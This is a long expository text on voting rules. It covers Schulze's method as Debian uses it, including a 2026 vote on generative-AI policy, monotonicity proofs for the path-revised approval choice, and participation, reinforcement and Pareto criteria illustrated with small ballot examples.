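The best-known user of Schulze's method with a default option is Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system. Its members adopted the method in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. According to Schulze, more than 200 organisations with over four million members now use the method in some form.

In its constitution, Debian (2022) names the default option "None of the above" and explains that voters find the options they rank above it acceptable and those below it unacceptable. The count proceeds in stages:

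1. Any option that too few voters rank above the default option is out. The minimum depends on the number of members.
2. Any option that does not beat the default option is out. Some decisions need a larger majority, such as three to one.
3. Among the options left, the count finds those that can answer every chain of defeats against them with a chain of defeats in return.
4. If there are defeats among these options, the weakest one is cancelled, and the count returns to the third stage. Otherwise the winner is among them, and a casting vote settles any tie.

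The last two stages are another way to carry out Schulze's method, but the second stage can change the winner. In the 100-voter example, b loses to the default option and drops out. Candidate a then faces the default option alone and wins by 60 to 40, whereas Schulze's method without this stage chooses the default option. In Bern, the amendment would drop out and parliament's proposal would win. Schulze's method and the path-revised approval choice can both elect an option that a majority ranks below the default option, but Debian's rule never does.

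When there is no cycle, the rules often agree. In August 2026, Debian's members voted on eight proposals about the use of large language models in the project. Debian (2026) reports 425 votes. Two proposals failed to beat the default option, including one to ban contributions made with such models, which needed a three-to-one majority and lost by 144 to 257. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other proposal and also the default option, by 281 to 126. Path-revised approval would have chosen the same proposal. The strongest path from the default option to the winner has strength 154, so the winner's acceptability is 281 − 154 = 127. The next highest acceptability is 112.

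## How is monotonicity proved for rules that revise scores?

Approval voting is monotonic because raising a candidate leaves every rival's score unchanged. Under the path-revised approval choice, raising a candidate can also raise a rival's score. In this rule, "a is good" and "b is preferable to a" together make an argument that b is good, so voters who start to approve a also strengthen the argument for b. If b could gain more than a, raising a might make it lose, so the proof has to show that b never gains more.

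### A raise that also helps a rival

In the 100-voter example, 25 voters cast a | b, 35 cast b a | and 40 cast | b a. Revised support and opposition are path scores against the default option. Both candidates start with an acceptability of 60 − 65 = −5, so the default option wins. Now suppose some of the 40 voters who approve neither candidate switch from | b a to a | b, which raises a and changes nothing else.

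| Voters who switch | Acceptability of a | Acceptability of b | Winning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 − 65 = −5 | 60 − 65 = −5 | default option |
| 5 | 65 − 65 = 0 | 65 − 65 = 0 | a, b and default option |
| 7 | 67 − 65 = 2 | 67 − 65 = 2 | a and b |
| 8 | 68 − 65 = 3 | 67 − 65 = 2 | a |
| 10 | 70 − 65 = 5 | 65 − 65 = 0 | a |

The first seven switches help b as much as a, although nobody new approves b and the seven voters now rank it last. The argument for b is as strong as the weaker of its two premises, approval of a and preference for b over a. At the start, 60 voters approve a and 75 prefer b to a, so each new approval of a strengthens the argument by one vote. After eight switches, 68 voters approve a but only 67 prefer b to a, so each further switch weakens the argument by one vote.

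If a lottery breaks the tie after seven switches, b may win. The seven voters prefer the default option to b, and the default option was winning before they switched, so they may well regret switching. This does not violate monotonicity, because a was not a winner at the start. From the fifth switch on, a is always in the winning set.

### More support never lowers a proposition's acceptability

Two theorems by Camps and colleagues apply to rules that revise scores. The first, Theorem 2.7 in their 2011 article, is about propositions in general, such as "x is good" or "x is preferable to y". The acceptability of a proposition p is its revised support minus the revised support of its negation. According to the theorem, if the original support for p rises and no other original support changes, the acceptability of p does not fall.

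The proof must handle the case where the revised support for the negation also rises. *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) proves the theorem in three steps.

1. The revision only takes maxima and minima. Every revised support therefore equals one of the original supports, and it changes without jumps. As the original support for p grows, the revised support for any proposition q is constant at first, then equal to the support for p, then constant again. In the 100-voter example, if only the number of voters who approve a varies, the revised support for b is 35 until that number reaches 35. It then matches the number up to 75, and stays at 75 from there on.

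2. Suppose the revised support for p is already higher than its original support. Raising the original support up to the revised level then changes nothing, because the revision has already put p there. So a revised support can rise only when the revised support for p equals its original support.

3. If the revised support for the negation stays the same, the acceptability of p cannot fall, because the revised support for p never falls. If it rises, it equals the original support for p by step 1, and so does the revised support for p by step 2. The two are then equal, so the acceptability of p is zero and stays zero while both rise.

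Theorem 2.7 does not imply that the path-revised approval choice is monotonic, for two reasons. First, it compares a proposition only with its own negation, whereas the rule elects the candidate with the highest acceptability. The theorem guarantees that additional approvals never reduce a's acceptability, but it would allow b's to rise from −5 to +1 while a's rises from −5 to 0. Second, voters who move x past a rival z add support to "x is preferable to z". The theorem then guarantees that the acceptability of that preference does not fall, but it does not cover "x is good", which the rule uses.

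### Theorem 7.1

The second result, Theorem 7.1 in the same article, closes both gaps. Suppose some voters raise x and change nothing else. Camps and colleagues prove that the acceptability of x does not fall. They also prove that if it was at least as high as that of a rival y, it still is, and if it was strictly higher, it remains strictly higher.

The proof works with the pairwise counts V(x, z) and changes them one vote at a time. There are four kinds of change:

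- V(x, 0), the number of voters who approve x, rises;
- V(0, x), the number who disapprove of x, falls;
- V(x, z) rises for some rival z;
- V(z, x) falls for some rival z.

When a voter moves x past z, the last two changes happen at once, but the proof makes them one after the other. After the first of these, the counts may not match any possible set of ballots. This does not matter because the rule depends only on the counts.

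The first part of the theorem holds because a strongest path never has to visit an option twice. A path from x to the default option therefore leaves x and does not return, so it uses one count for x and none against it. Likewise, a path from the default option to x uses one count against x and none for it. Raising x therefore cannot lower the revised support for x or increase the revised opposition to it.

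However, a path between y and the default option may pass through x, and such a path uses both kinds of count. Raising x can help y in this way, either by increasing y's revised support or by reducing its revised opposition. In each of the four cases, whenever y benefits, its score equals the corresponding score of x both before and after the change.

**Approval of x rises.** Let V(x, 0) rise from k to k + 1. Every candidate's revised opposition stays the same, because a path that starts at the default option never returns to it. Suppose the revised support for y rises.

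- The path responsible must run from y to x and then from x to the default option, and the last link must be its weakest. The revised support for y therefore rises from k to k + 1, and the part of the path from y to x has a strength of at least k + 1.
- The revised support for x was at least k before the change, because k voters approved x directly. If it had been higher, then joining the path from y to x with the strongest path from x to the default option would already have given y a revised support of k + 1. So it was exactly k.
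- After the change, the revised support for x is k + 1.

Candidates x and y thus have equal revised support and gain the same amount. In the example, the first switch raises the number of voters who approve a from 60 to 61, and the revised support for both candidates rises from 60 to 61.

**Disapproval of x falls.** Let V(0, x) fall from k to k − 1. Then no revised support changes. Now suppose the revised opposition to y falls.

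- Every strongest path from the default option to y must have started with the link to x, and that link must have been the weakest. So the revised opposition to y falls from k to k − 1, and the part of the path from x to y has a strength of at least k.
- If the revised opposition to x were still k or more, joining that path with the one from x to y would keep the revised opposition to y at k.
- So the revised opposition to x falls from k to k − 1 as well.

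Suppose b is raised instead of a in the original 100-voter profile, with some of the 40 voters switching from | b a to b | a. At the start, 65 voters disapprove of b, and because 75 prefer b to a, the revised opposition to a is also 65. Each of the first 25 switches lowers the opposition to both candidates by one vote, while the revised support for both stays at 60. Each candidate therefore has an acceptability of 5 after 10 switches and 20 after 25. The 26th switch puts b ahead by 22 to 20, because the opposition to a stays at 40, the number of voters who disapprove of a directly.

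**Preference for x rises.** Let V(x, z) rise from k to k + 1. The revised opposition to x does not change, and the revised opposition to y cannot fall, which does not help y. Suppose the revised support for y rises.

- The path responsible runs from y to x, then to z, and on to the default option. The link from x to z is its weakest, so the revised support for y rises from k to k + 1, and the other parts of the path have a strength of at least k + 1.
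- The part of this path that starts at x is itself a path from x to the default option. It gives x a revised support of at least k before the change and at least k + 1 after it.
- Before the change, the revised support for x cannot have been more than k, since y would then have had k + 1 already, by way of x.

Again both rise from k to k + 1. Showing this case takes at least three candidates. Here are ten voters:

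- 2 voters: b a c |
- 2 voters: a c | b
- 3 voters: c | b a
- 3 voters: | b c a

Suppose the last three voters move a past c, one after another. The number who prefer a to c rises from 4 to 7.

| Voters who switch | V(a, c) | Revised support for a | Revised support for b | Acceptability of a | Acceptability of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −4 | −3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
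| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1 |

The first switch makes a's score equal to b's, and the next two raise both scores. The argument for b depends on a and c, since eight voters prefer b to a, a growing number prefer a to c, and seven approve of c.

**Preference against x falls.** Camps and colleagues omit this case and the one about disapproval because they mirror the other two. Turning every ballot upside down swaps each count with its opposite, turns support into opposition, and changes the sign of every acceptability. The previous argument, run backwards, then shows that if V(z, x) falls from k to k − 1 and the revised opposition to y falls with it, the revised opposition to x also falls from k to k − 1.

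Turning the ten ballots upside down, with the three switches already made, gives an example in which a is among the winners:

- 2 voters: | c a b
- 2 voters: b | c a
- 3 voters: a b | c
- 3 voters: c a b |

Candidates a and b each have revised support of 8 and revised opposition of 7, so they tie with a score of 1, ahead of c with 0. The last three voters then move a past c, one after another.

| Voters who switch | V(c, a) | Revised opposition to a | Revised opposition to b | Acceptability of a | Acceptability of b |
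|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The argument against b was that seven voters disapprove of c, seven prefer c to a, and eight prefer a to b. Raising a weakens this argument by reducing the number who prefer c to a. The third switch no longer helps b, because another argument against b, that seven voters disapprove of c and five prefer c to b, has a strength of 5.

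### What the proof gives

In all four cases, either the change does not help y, or x and y gain the same amount. The acceptability of x therefore never falls relative to that of y, even if x was behind, and this result is slightly stronger than the theorem.

So if x was a winner, it stays one. No other candidate can join the winning set, because any rival that was behind x stays behind. The default option cannot join it either, because it wins only if no candidate's acceptability is above zero, and x's acceptability has not fallen. The rule therefore satisfies Peleg's stricter condition and remains monotonic if officials break ties by a fixed order.

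The default option can also be the winner, and voters raise it by withdrawing approvals. Every path that supports a candidate ends at the default option, and every path that opposes one starts there. Withdrawing approvals can therefore only reduce the candidates' acceptabilities, so the default option still wins.

The proof uses only counts, so it covers the general form of monotonicity from the first section, including for incomplete ballots. Camps and colleagues state the result in this form in their article on the path-revised approval choice.

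### Schulze's method and ties

Schulze's method uses the same path scores, but its monotonicity proof is much shorter. An option x is among the winners if V\*(x, y) ≥ V\*(y, x) for every other option y. Raising x cannot weaken any path that starts at x or strengthen any path that ends at x, so these inequalities still hold. The proof is short because x is one of the two options in every comparison that decides whether x wins. The path-revised approval choice, by contrast, compares x with y through the default option, and y's scores against that option may depend on x.

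Schulze also proves that the winning set can only shrink when voters raise one of its members, which is again Peleg's condition. Suppose x is a winner and h is not. Some other winner g beats h, meaning that V\*(g, h) > V\*(h, g). If x beats h, it still does after the raise, so h stays out of the winning set. Otherwise x ties with h, and x also ties with g because both are winners. The raise, made one vote at a time, could then make h a winner in only two ways.

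- **It weakens the strongest path from g to h.** This path must then pass through x, so V\*(g, x) and V\*(x, h) are both at least V\*(g, h). Because of the ties, V\*(x, g) and V\*(h, x) are too. Joining the paths from h to x and from x to g gives V\*(h, g) ≥ V\*(g, h), which contradicts the victory of g.
- **It strengthens the strongest path from h to g.** The weakest link of this path must then be one that leaves x, so V\*(h, x) > V\*(h, g). Since V\*(g, h) > V\*(h, g) as well, joining the paths from g to h and from h to x gives V\*(g, x) > V\*(h, g). Because of the tie, V\*(x, g) > V\*(h, g). But joining the paths from h to x and from x to g would then make V\*(h, g) larger than itself.

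These proofs rely on comparing path scores directly. Ties between path scores need not be transitive, since x may tie with y and y with z even though z beats x. Someone who wants a complete ranking of the options might therefore chain the ties together and count x as a winner if, for every other option, there is a sequence from x to that option in which each member at least ties with the next. Camps and colleagues call these winners the path-top choices. They include every winner found by direct comparison, and the two sets are the same when no path scores tie, but the rule that selects the path-top choices is not monotonic.

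Their counterexample has ten voters and five options:

- 2 voters: e a c d b
- 1 voter each: a d b e c, b a c e d, b c a d e, b c d e a, b e c a d, d a b c e, e c a d b and b d c a e

Seven of the ten voters prefer a to d, seven prefer b to c, seven prefer b to e, and seven prefer c to d. The other six pairs are tied at 5 to 5. The path scores follow:

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | over e |
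|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **c** | 5 | 5 | – | 7 | 5 |
| **d** | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | 5 |
| **e** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

Nothing beats a or b, so they are Schulze's winners. Option d loses to a, b and c, but it ties with e, e ties with a, a ties with b, and b beats c. So a chain leads from d to every other option, and d is a path-top choice, as are the other four options.

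Now the voter with the ballot b d c a e raises d to first place, voting d b c a e. Six voters now prefer d to b, and the path scores become:

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **c** | 5 | 6 | – | 7 | 6 |
| **d** | 5 | 6 | 6 | – | 6 |
| **e** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

None of d's own scores has got worse. It has gained a vote against b, c and e, and it now beats e. But option a has gained too, because a strong path leads from a through d to b. Option a now beats all the others and is the only path-top choice, so d no longer wins because a voter raised it. The chain that made d a winner ran through a's ties with e and b, and the raise broke both ties.

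Under the Schulze method, the same change reduces the set of winners from a and b to a alone. This does not violate monotonicity, because the voter raised neither a nor b.

Such ties can occur even when the number of voters is odd and no pairwise contest is tied, because the strongest paths between two options in the two directions may share their weakest link. The path-revised approval choice avoids the problem because it ranks candidates by a single number, their acceptability. If x and y have the same acceptability, and y and z do too, then so do x and z.

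### Searching small elections

A computer can test a rule by listing every profile of a given size, trying every elementary step that raises a winner, and checking that the winner still wins. With two candidates, there are six possible ballots with an approval line, so 100 voters can form 96,560,646 profiles. With three candidates, there are 24 possible ballots, so ten voters can form 92,561,040 profiles and twenty voters can form about 960 billion.

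Such a search finds failures easily. Seventeen voters ranking three candidates can form only 26,334 profiles, so a program would find the failures of instant runoff almost immediately. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence that a rule is monotonic. Nanson's rule, for example, is monotonic with three candidates for any number of voters, but fails with four.

For some rules, a finite search can cover every electorate. Schulze's winners depend only on the order of the pairwise counts. Three options have six counts, which can be in 4,683 different orders if ties are allowed. Checking these orders would show whether the rule is monotonic for three options and any number of voters. Four options have about 28 billion orders. This kind of search does not work for the path-revised approval choice, which subtracts one path score from another, so the sizes of the counts matter as well as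 their order.

In *Reasoning About Vote Counting Schemes Using Light-Weight and Heavy-Weight Methods*, Beckert, Bormer and colleagues (2024) used two methods to check that plurality voting is monotonic. The light-weight method is bounded model checking, in which a program checks all inputs up to a fixed size. The heavy-weight method is interactive proof, in which a person guides the software through an argument that covers inputs of every size.

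### Formal proofs

In a formal proof, a program called a proof assistant checks every logical step. The main strategyproofness results in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) rest on a fact that a program for logical satisfiability problems had established. There was no complete proof that a person could read, so the researchers derived the results directly from the definitions in the proof assistant Isabelle. A reader then has to trust only Isabelle's small core and the translation of the definitions.

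In one of several projects on single-winner rules, Diekhoff, Kirsten and Krämer use Isabelle to build rules from small modules (*Verified Construction of Fair Voting Rules*). Each module sorts the candidates into those elected, those rejected and those deferred to a later module. A companion paper by Diekhoff and colleagues describes how modules can run one after another, side by side or in a loop. By general theorems, the properties of the whole rule follow from those of its modules, so nobody has to prove them from scratch for each new rule.

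This approach suits rules that work in stages. For example, approval voting with a runoff has one module that defers the two most approved candidates and another that elects the majority's choice between them. The whole rule is monotonic because raising a finalist does not change whom the first module defers. Instant runoff repeats a module that rejects the candidate with the fewest first places, and raising a surviving candidate can change whom that module rejects. *Proof Composition and Refinement of Voting Systems Using Isabelle/HOL* (Kirsten, 2025) presents continuing work on this approach.

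In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) developed a framework for voting theory in Lean, another proof assistant. They note that earlier formal work in social choice had concentrated on impossibility theorems, and they also want to verify the properties of particular voting methods. They let the sets of candidates and voters vary because some of these properties concern what happens when a candidate or voter is added.

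*Machine Checked Properties of the Schulze Method* reports a proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, that an implementation of Schulze's method always elects the Condorcet winner. It leaves monotonicity for future work. Pattinson and Tiwari (2017), in *Schulze Voting as Evidence Carrying Computation*, specify the method so that each count also produces evidence for its result, which outsiders can check without trusting the program. This evidence protects against errors in a particular count but does not show that the method is monotonic. *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (2025) presents verified programs for rules including instant runoff and the single transferable vote, but even a correct program for instant runoff violates monotonicity.

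None of these projects deals with the path-revised approval choice. A formal proof of Theorem 7.1 would need few definitions, since the theorem concerns a finite table of counts, paths through it, maxima and minima. It would have three parts: a lemma that joins paths and removes loops, the four cases, and a separate proof that raising a candidate on a ballot changes the counts only in the four ways listed. The last part depends on how officials treat candidates left off a ballot. If they do not compare listed candidates with omitted ones, a voter who adds x at the end of a ballot adds votes for the other listed candidates over x, and the theorem does not apply.

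## What can still go wrong under a monotonic rule?

As Sanver remarks, monotonicity does not distinguish between approval voting, fallback voting, preference approval voting and approval voting with a runoff, since all four satisfy it. The Swiss procedures and the path-revised approval choice satisfy it too. But a winner may still lose when voters raise another candidate, when more people vote, or when a new candidate enters, and the rules differ in these respects.

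### Approving a second choice can defeat the first

Brams and Sanver give an example with seven voters:

- 1 voter: a b | c d
- 3 voters: b | a c d
- 2 voters: c a | b d
- 1 voter: d | a b c

Candidate b has four approvals, a has three, c has two and d has one. Approval voting, fallback voting and preference approval voting all elect b, the only majority-approved candidate. (Brams and Sanver name a as the fallback winner, but a has only three votes at level 2.)

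Now suppose the three voters who approve only b decide that a is acceptable too, and vote b a | c d. Candidate a rises to six approvals while b stays at four. Approval voting now elects a, and so does fallback voting, at level 2. Under preference approval voting, both candidates are majority-approved and a beats b by 4 to 3, so a wins there too. By approving a, the three voters have caused their favourite, b, to lose.

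This does not violate monotonicity, because the voters raised a, and a gained from it. Candidate b lost only because a rival became stronger. In this example, the rule violates later-no-harm, the property that made instant runoff attractive to the Minnesota court.

Under the path-revised approval choice, a, b and the default option tie before the change, and a wins alone after it. Approval voting with a runoff elects a both times, since a and b remain the finalists. The problem can still occur under this rule, though. Suppose 4 voters cast b | a c, 3 cast c | a b and 2 cast a | b c. Candidates b and c reach the runoff, which b wins 6 to 3. If two of the four voters who approve b also approve a, then a replaces c in the runoff and beats b 5 to 4.

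Voters who foresee this may approve fewer candidates than they find acceptable. In another of Brams and Sanver's examples, 3 voters cast a b | c d, 2 cast c | a b d and 2 cast d b | a c. Candidate b wins with five approvals. If the first three voters withdraw their approval of b, their favourite a wins with three approvals to two for each rival. Approving more candidates can also help. If all ballots stay as they were except that the two supporters of c also approve a, then a and b have five approvals each, and preference approval voting elects a, whom these two voters prefer to b.

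Polls may help elect the Condorcet winner. Brams and Sanver consider three candidates on a line from left to right, none the first choice of a majority. Voters start by approving only their favourite, and also approve their second choice if a poll shows their worst candidate ahead. The middle candidate, who is the Condorcet winner, then wins under both fallback voting and preference approval voting. This result may not last, though, because some of the voters who approved the middle candidate after the poll may be able to elect their favourite by withdrawing that approval.

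### Turning out to vote can backfire

Participation requires that no voter get a worse result by casting a sincere ballot than by staying home. A violation is called the no-show paradox, which Fishburn and Brams first observed under the single transferable vote. Monotonicity does not guarantee participation, because a new ballot supports several candidates at once.

Approval voting satisfies the participation criterion. If a new voter prefers x to y, their ballot cannot approve y without approving x, so it never helps y overtake x.

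Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no single-winner rule can both satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a SAT solver to show that 12 voters are enough. They also found a rule that satisfies both requirements for up to 11 voters, so the bound cannot be lower.

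A one-page proof with 25 voters uses a fact about any rule that satisfies participation and always elects a Condorcet winner. When the number of voters is odd, *if a beats b by a larger margin than anyone beats a, then b does not win.* Suppose b did win, and let k be the margin of a's worst defeat. Add k + 1 voters who rank b first and a second. By participation b must still win, since otherwise one of the new voters would have made b, their favourite, lose by turning up. But a's margin against every other rival has risen by k + 1, so a now beats them all. Its margin over b was at least k + 2, because all margins are odd, and has fallen by k + 1, so a still beats b. This makes a the Condorcet winner, so b cannot win.

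Now take fifteen voters:

- 3 voters: a d c b
- 3 voters: a d b c
- 5 voters: d b c a
- 4 voters: b c a d

Candidate a's worst defeat is by 3 votes, and a beats d by 5, so d does not win. Candidate d's worst defeat is by 5, and d beats b by 7, so b does not win. Candidate b's worst defeat is by 7, and b beats c by 9, so c does not win, which leaves a as the winner.

Four more voters now arrive with the ballot c a b d. Candidate b then beats c by 5 and loses to nobody by more than 3, so c does not win. Candidate c beats a by 7 and loses to nobody by more than 5, so a does not win either. The winner must be b or d, and the four new voters rank both below a, so they would have got a better result by not voting. The largest electorate the proof needs is 25 voters, these 19 plus the 6 added to rule out a.

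Preference approval voting does not always elect the Condorcet winner, who may lack majority approval. But it does so when every voter approves every candidate, so the theorem applies to it once a fixed order breaks ties. Kamwa shows that three candidates are enough for it to fail:

- 6 voters: b | a c
- 4 voters: a b | c
- 3 voters: b a | c
- 3 voters: c | a b
- 2 voters: c a | b
- 1 voter: a | b c

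Of the 19 voters, 10 approve a and 13 approve b, and a wins because it beats b by 10 to 9. If the three b a | c voters stay at home, only 7 of the remaining 16 approve a, so a loses its majority and b, the absent voters' favourite, wins. The Swiss procedures give the same two results.

Kamwa's example for fallback voting has twelve voters, four of whom cast b a | c. With their votes, a wins at level 2 by 8 to 7. Without them, b is the first to reach a majority, at level 3.

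Kamwa also concludes that preference approval voting is vulnerable to abstention only when the winner wins by beating the other majority-approved candidates, and that fallback voting is safe when the winner emerges at the first or the last level. Only the claim about the first level holds. In the proof, Kamwa dismisses abstentions by voters who do not approve the winner, but these abstentions can lower the number of votes needed for a majority. Suppose 5 voters cast b a | c, 1 casts a | b c and 5 cast c | b a. Only a has a majority, with 6 approvals out of 11, so a wins on approvals alone. If two of c's supporters abstain, b's 5 approvals become a majority of 9. Candidate b then beats a by 8 to 1, and the two abstainers prefer b to a.

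Fallback voting can fail at the last level for the same reason. With 3 voters for a | b c, 2 for b c a |, 2 for b | a c and 2 for c | b a, candidate a wins at level 3 with five of nine votes. If the two c | b a voters stay home, b has four of seven first places and wins at level 1.

Approval voting with a runoff violates participation as well. If 5 voters cast a | b c, 4 cast b | a c and 3 cast c | b a, then b beats a in the runoff by 7 to 5. Two more voters with the ballot c | b a would put c into the runoff instead of b, and a would beat c by 9 to 5.

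Camps and colleagues do not discuss participation for the path-revised approval choice, but this rule violates it too, as twenty voters show:

- 5 voters: a | b d c
- 5 voters: a c | b d
- 4 voters: b d c | a
- 3 voters: b c | a d
- 2 voters: b | a d c
- 1 voter: a b c | d

Suppose two more voters arrive and cast c a b | d. Acceptability, the revised support minus the revised opposition, changes as follows:

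| | Twenty voters | With the two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 13 − 9 = 4 | 13 − 9 = 4 |
| **b** | 13 − 10 = 3 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| **c** | 13 − 11 = 2 | 15 − 11 = 4 |
| **d** | 11 − 16 = −5 | 11 − 18 = −7 |

The newcomers prefer a to b, but their votes change the winner from a to b. They raise approval of c from 13 to 15. Since 15 voters prefer b to c, the argument that b is good because it is preferable to c gains two votes. The same argument for a gains nothing, because only 13 voters prefer a to c.

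A monotonic rule can still violate reinforcement, which requires that if two groups of voters separately elect the same candidate, they also elect that candidate together. Approval voting satisfies reinforcement because approvals add up, but Kamwa shows that fallback voting and preference approval voting do not. Under fallback voting, suppose that in one district 3 voters cast a b | c and 2 cast b | a c, so a wins at level 1. In another, 2 voters cast a | b c, 2 cast b a | c, and one each cast a b | c, b | a c and c | a b, so a wins at level 2 by 5 to 4. When the districts are combined, no candidate has a majority of first places, and b wins at level 2 by 9 to 8.

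### When one vote decides

Camps and colleagues raise a different worry with an almost even split:

- 500,001 voters: a b |
- 500,000 voters: b | a

In an election with about a million voters, everyone approves b. Only a bare majority approves a, and the same voters prefer a to b. Approval voting and the path-revised approval choice elect b. Fallback voting, preference approval voting, the Swiss procedures and approval voting with a runoff all elect a, which leads by one vote in preferences but trails by half a million approvals.

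Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from an election. Fallback voting and preference approval voting always elect a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first, if those voters approve of that candidate, and Kamwa considers this an advantage of both rules.

If one voter moves from the larger group to the smaller, a loses under all of these rules. One vote can decide a close election under any reasonable rule, so this alone is no objection. But Camps and colleagues argue that if a wins on one side of the point where the result changes and b wins on the other, the two should tie at that point. Their formal condition, *upper semicontinuity*, requires that, for any profile, every other profile with sufficiently similar proportions of each ballot have no winners outside the first profile's winning set.

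Suppose exactly half of the voters cast a b | and half cast b | a. Approval voting with a runoff declares a tie. Fallback voting, preference approval voting and the Swiss procedures elect b alone, because a no longer has a majority. But a wins in profiles arbitrarily close to this one, so these rules violate the condition.

Counting exactly half as a majority would produce a tie here under fallback voting and the Bern procedure, but it does not solve the problem in general. In a scaled-up version of another example by Camps and colleagues, there are 1,200 voters:

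- 400 voters: | b c a
- 300 voters: c a b |
- 200 voters: a b c |
- 100 voters each: a b | c, a c b | and b | c a

Suppose there are 1,200 voters, and candidates a, b and c have 700, 800 and 600 approvals. A majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If c loses one approval, only a and b have majority approval, and a wins by 700 to 500. If c gains one, all three have majority approval and form a cycle, and b wins under both preference approval voting and the two Swiss procedures. With exactly 600 approvals for c, the winner is a or b, depending on whether half counts as a majority, and there is no tie. The choice between a and b depends on whether c, which cannot win, is included in the comparison, even though a and b are not close in either approvals or their head-to-head vote.

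Approval voting and the path-revised approval choice satisfy upper semicontinuity because a candidate wins if its score is at least as high as every other candidate's. If this comparison holds in a sequence of profiles that approach a given profile, it also holds in that profile. The same reasoning applies to approval voting with a runoff, as long as all ties are left unbroken, and to instant runoff. A rule can therefore satisfy upper semicontinuity without being monotonic.

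One could object that real electorates have whole numbers of voters and may never land on the exact point of balance. Camps and colleagues reply, as they do for monotonicity, that what matters is whether a rule treats different profiles consistently. Still, this failure seems milder than a failure of monotonicity, because voters who set off such a jump have not necessarily hurt the candidate they meant to help.

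### A surely worthy candidate or a doubtfully best one

The Marquis de Condorcet did not always insist on electing the Condorcet winner. In 1789 he held that the first priority is to be sure of electing a worthy candidate, and he later illustrated this with an example. Five voters rank a first and c second, four rank b first and c second, and all nine consider c worthy of the office. A bare majority thinks a is the worthiest, but c may be the better choice, especially if the other four think a is unworthy.

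Condorcet's counting method of that period, the ancestor of fallback voting, would elect *a* immediately with five first places. If each voter approves only their first two choices, approval voting and the path-revised approval choice elect *c*.

Camps and colleagues prove that their rule achieves a precise version of Condorcet's aim. They measure the confidence that x is preferable to y by V\*(x, y) − V\*(y, x), where V\* is the path score. The acceptability of x is the confidence that x is preferable to the default option. If x wins with an acceptability above zero and y does not win, the acceptability of x is greater than the confidence that y is preferable to x. In the almost even split, b's acceptability is 500,001, while the confidence that a is preferable to b is 1.

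Let s(x) be the revised support for x and o(x) the revised opposition to x. Since y does not win, s(x) + o(y) > s(y) + o(x). Suppose the theorem fails, so that V\*(y, x) + o(x) ≥ s(x) + V\*(x, y).

- **If V\*(y, x) ≤ s(x),** joining the paths from y to x and from x to the default option gives s(y) ≥ V\*(y, x). The two inequalities above then give o(y) > V\*(x, y). A path from x to y can also run through the default option, so V\*(x, y) is at least the smaller of s(x) and o(y), and must therefore be at least s(x). The supposition now gives V\*(y, x) + o(x) ≥ 2s(x), and hence o(x) ≥ s(x).
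- **If V\*(y, x) > s(x),** the same joined path gives s(y) ≥ s(x), so o(y) > o(x). A path from the default option to x can run through y, so o(x) is at least the smaller of o(y) and V\*(y, x). It must therefore be at least V\*(y, x), which is more than s(x).

In both cases the acceptability of x is not above zero, which is a contradiction.

The guarantee applies to the approvals voters report, which may not be sincere. In the almost even split, the 500,001 voters who prefer a could elect a under either rule by withdrawing their approval of b. A majority that cares more about its favourite than about general agreement can thus elect that favourite if its members know they are a majority and act together.

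How often the rules disagree depends on the voters. Kamwa calculates the rates for three candidates and a very large electorate, using the impartial anonymous culture model of random profiles. When there is a Condorcet winner, preference approval voting elects it 99.7 percent of the time, fallback voting 76 percent and approval voting 65 percent. All three elect the same candidate in 59 percent of cases.

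### A candidate whom everyone ranks below another

If every voter prefers x to y, electing y is hard to defend. Kamwa cites Felsenthal's view that a rule that can do so should be disqualified, however rarely it happens. Economists name the requirement to avoid this outcome after Vilfredo Pareto, and Camps and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. Under the strong version y never wins, while under the weak version y may win only if it ties with x.

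Approval voting satisfies only the weak version. Anyone who approves y also approves x, so y never has more approvals than x, but the two tie if nobody draws the approval line between them. The path-revised approval choice also satisfies only the weak version. For example, a and b tie if every voter casts the ballot a b |.

The sources disagree about preference approval voting. Kamwa states that it never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below another, and Camps and colleagues state that such a candidate can tie. Three voters who approve everybody put this to the test:

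- 1 voter: x y z t |
- 1 voter: t x y z |
- 1 voter: z t x y |

All three voters prefer x to y. Candidate y beats z, z beats t, and t beats x, each by 2 votes to 1, so all four candidates are in the top cycle. Sanver defines the rule as electing the most approved members of the top cycle. Each candidate has three approvals, so all four win, including y. Camps and colleagues are therefore right about the rule as Sanver defines it, even without the tied rankings that some voters have in their own counterexample.

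Kamwa defines the approval winner as the candidate with strictly more approvals than any other, and sets ties aside. These ballots have no winner under that definition, so they do not contradict the claim. Kamwa proves only that y cannot win outright.

An actual election must break the tie. A lottery elects y a quarter of the time. A fixed order of the candidates elects y every time if y comes first, and any candidate placed first could be in y's position. It is safer to draw one ballot at random and elect the tied candidate it ranks highest. This never elects y, because x is also tied and every ballot ranks x above y. It also preserves monotonicity, because raising a winner never brings anyone new into the tie or lowers the winner on the ballot drawn.

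Fallback voting satisfies the strong version if the default option wins whenever nobody has a majority, as in Camps and colleagues' description. If y has a majority at some level, x already had one at the level before. In Brams and Sanver's version, y can tie with x when nobody has a majority. For example, if two voters cast x y | z t, one casts z | x y t and one casts t | x y z, then x and y tie with two approvals each.

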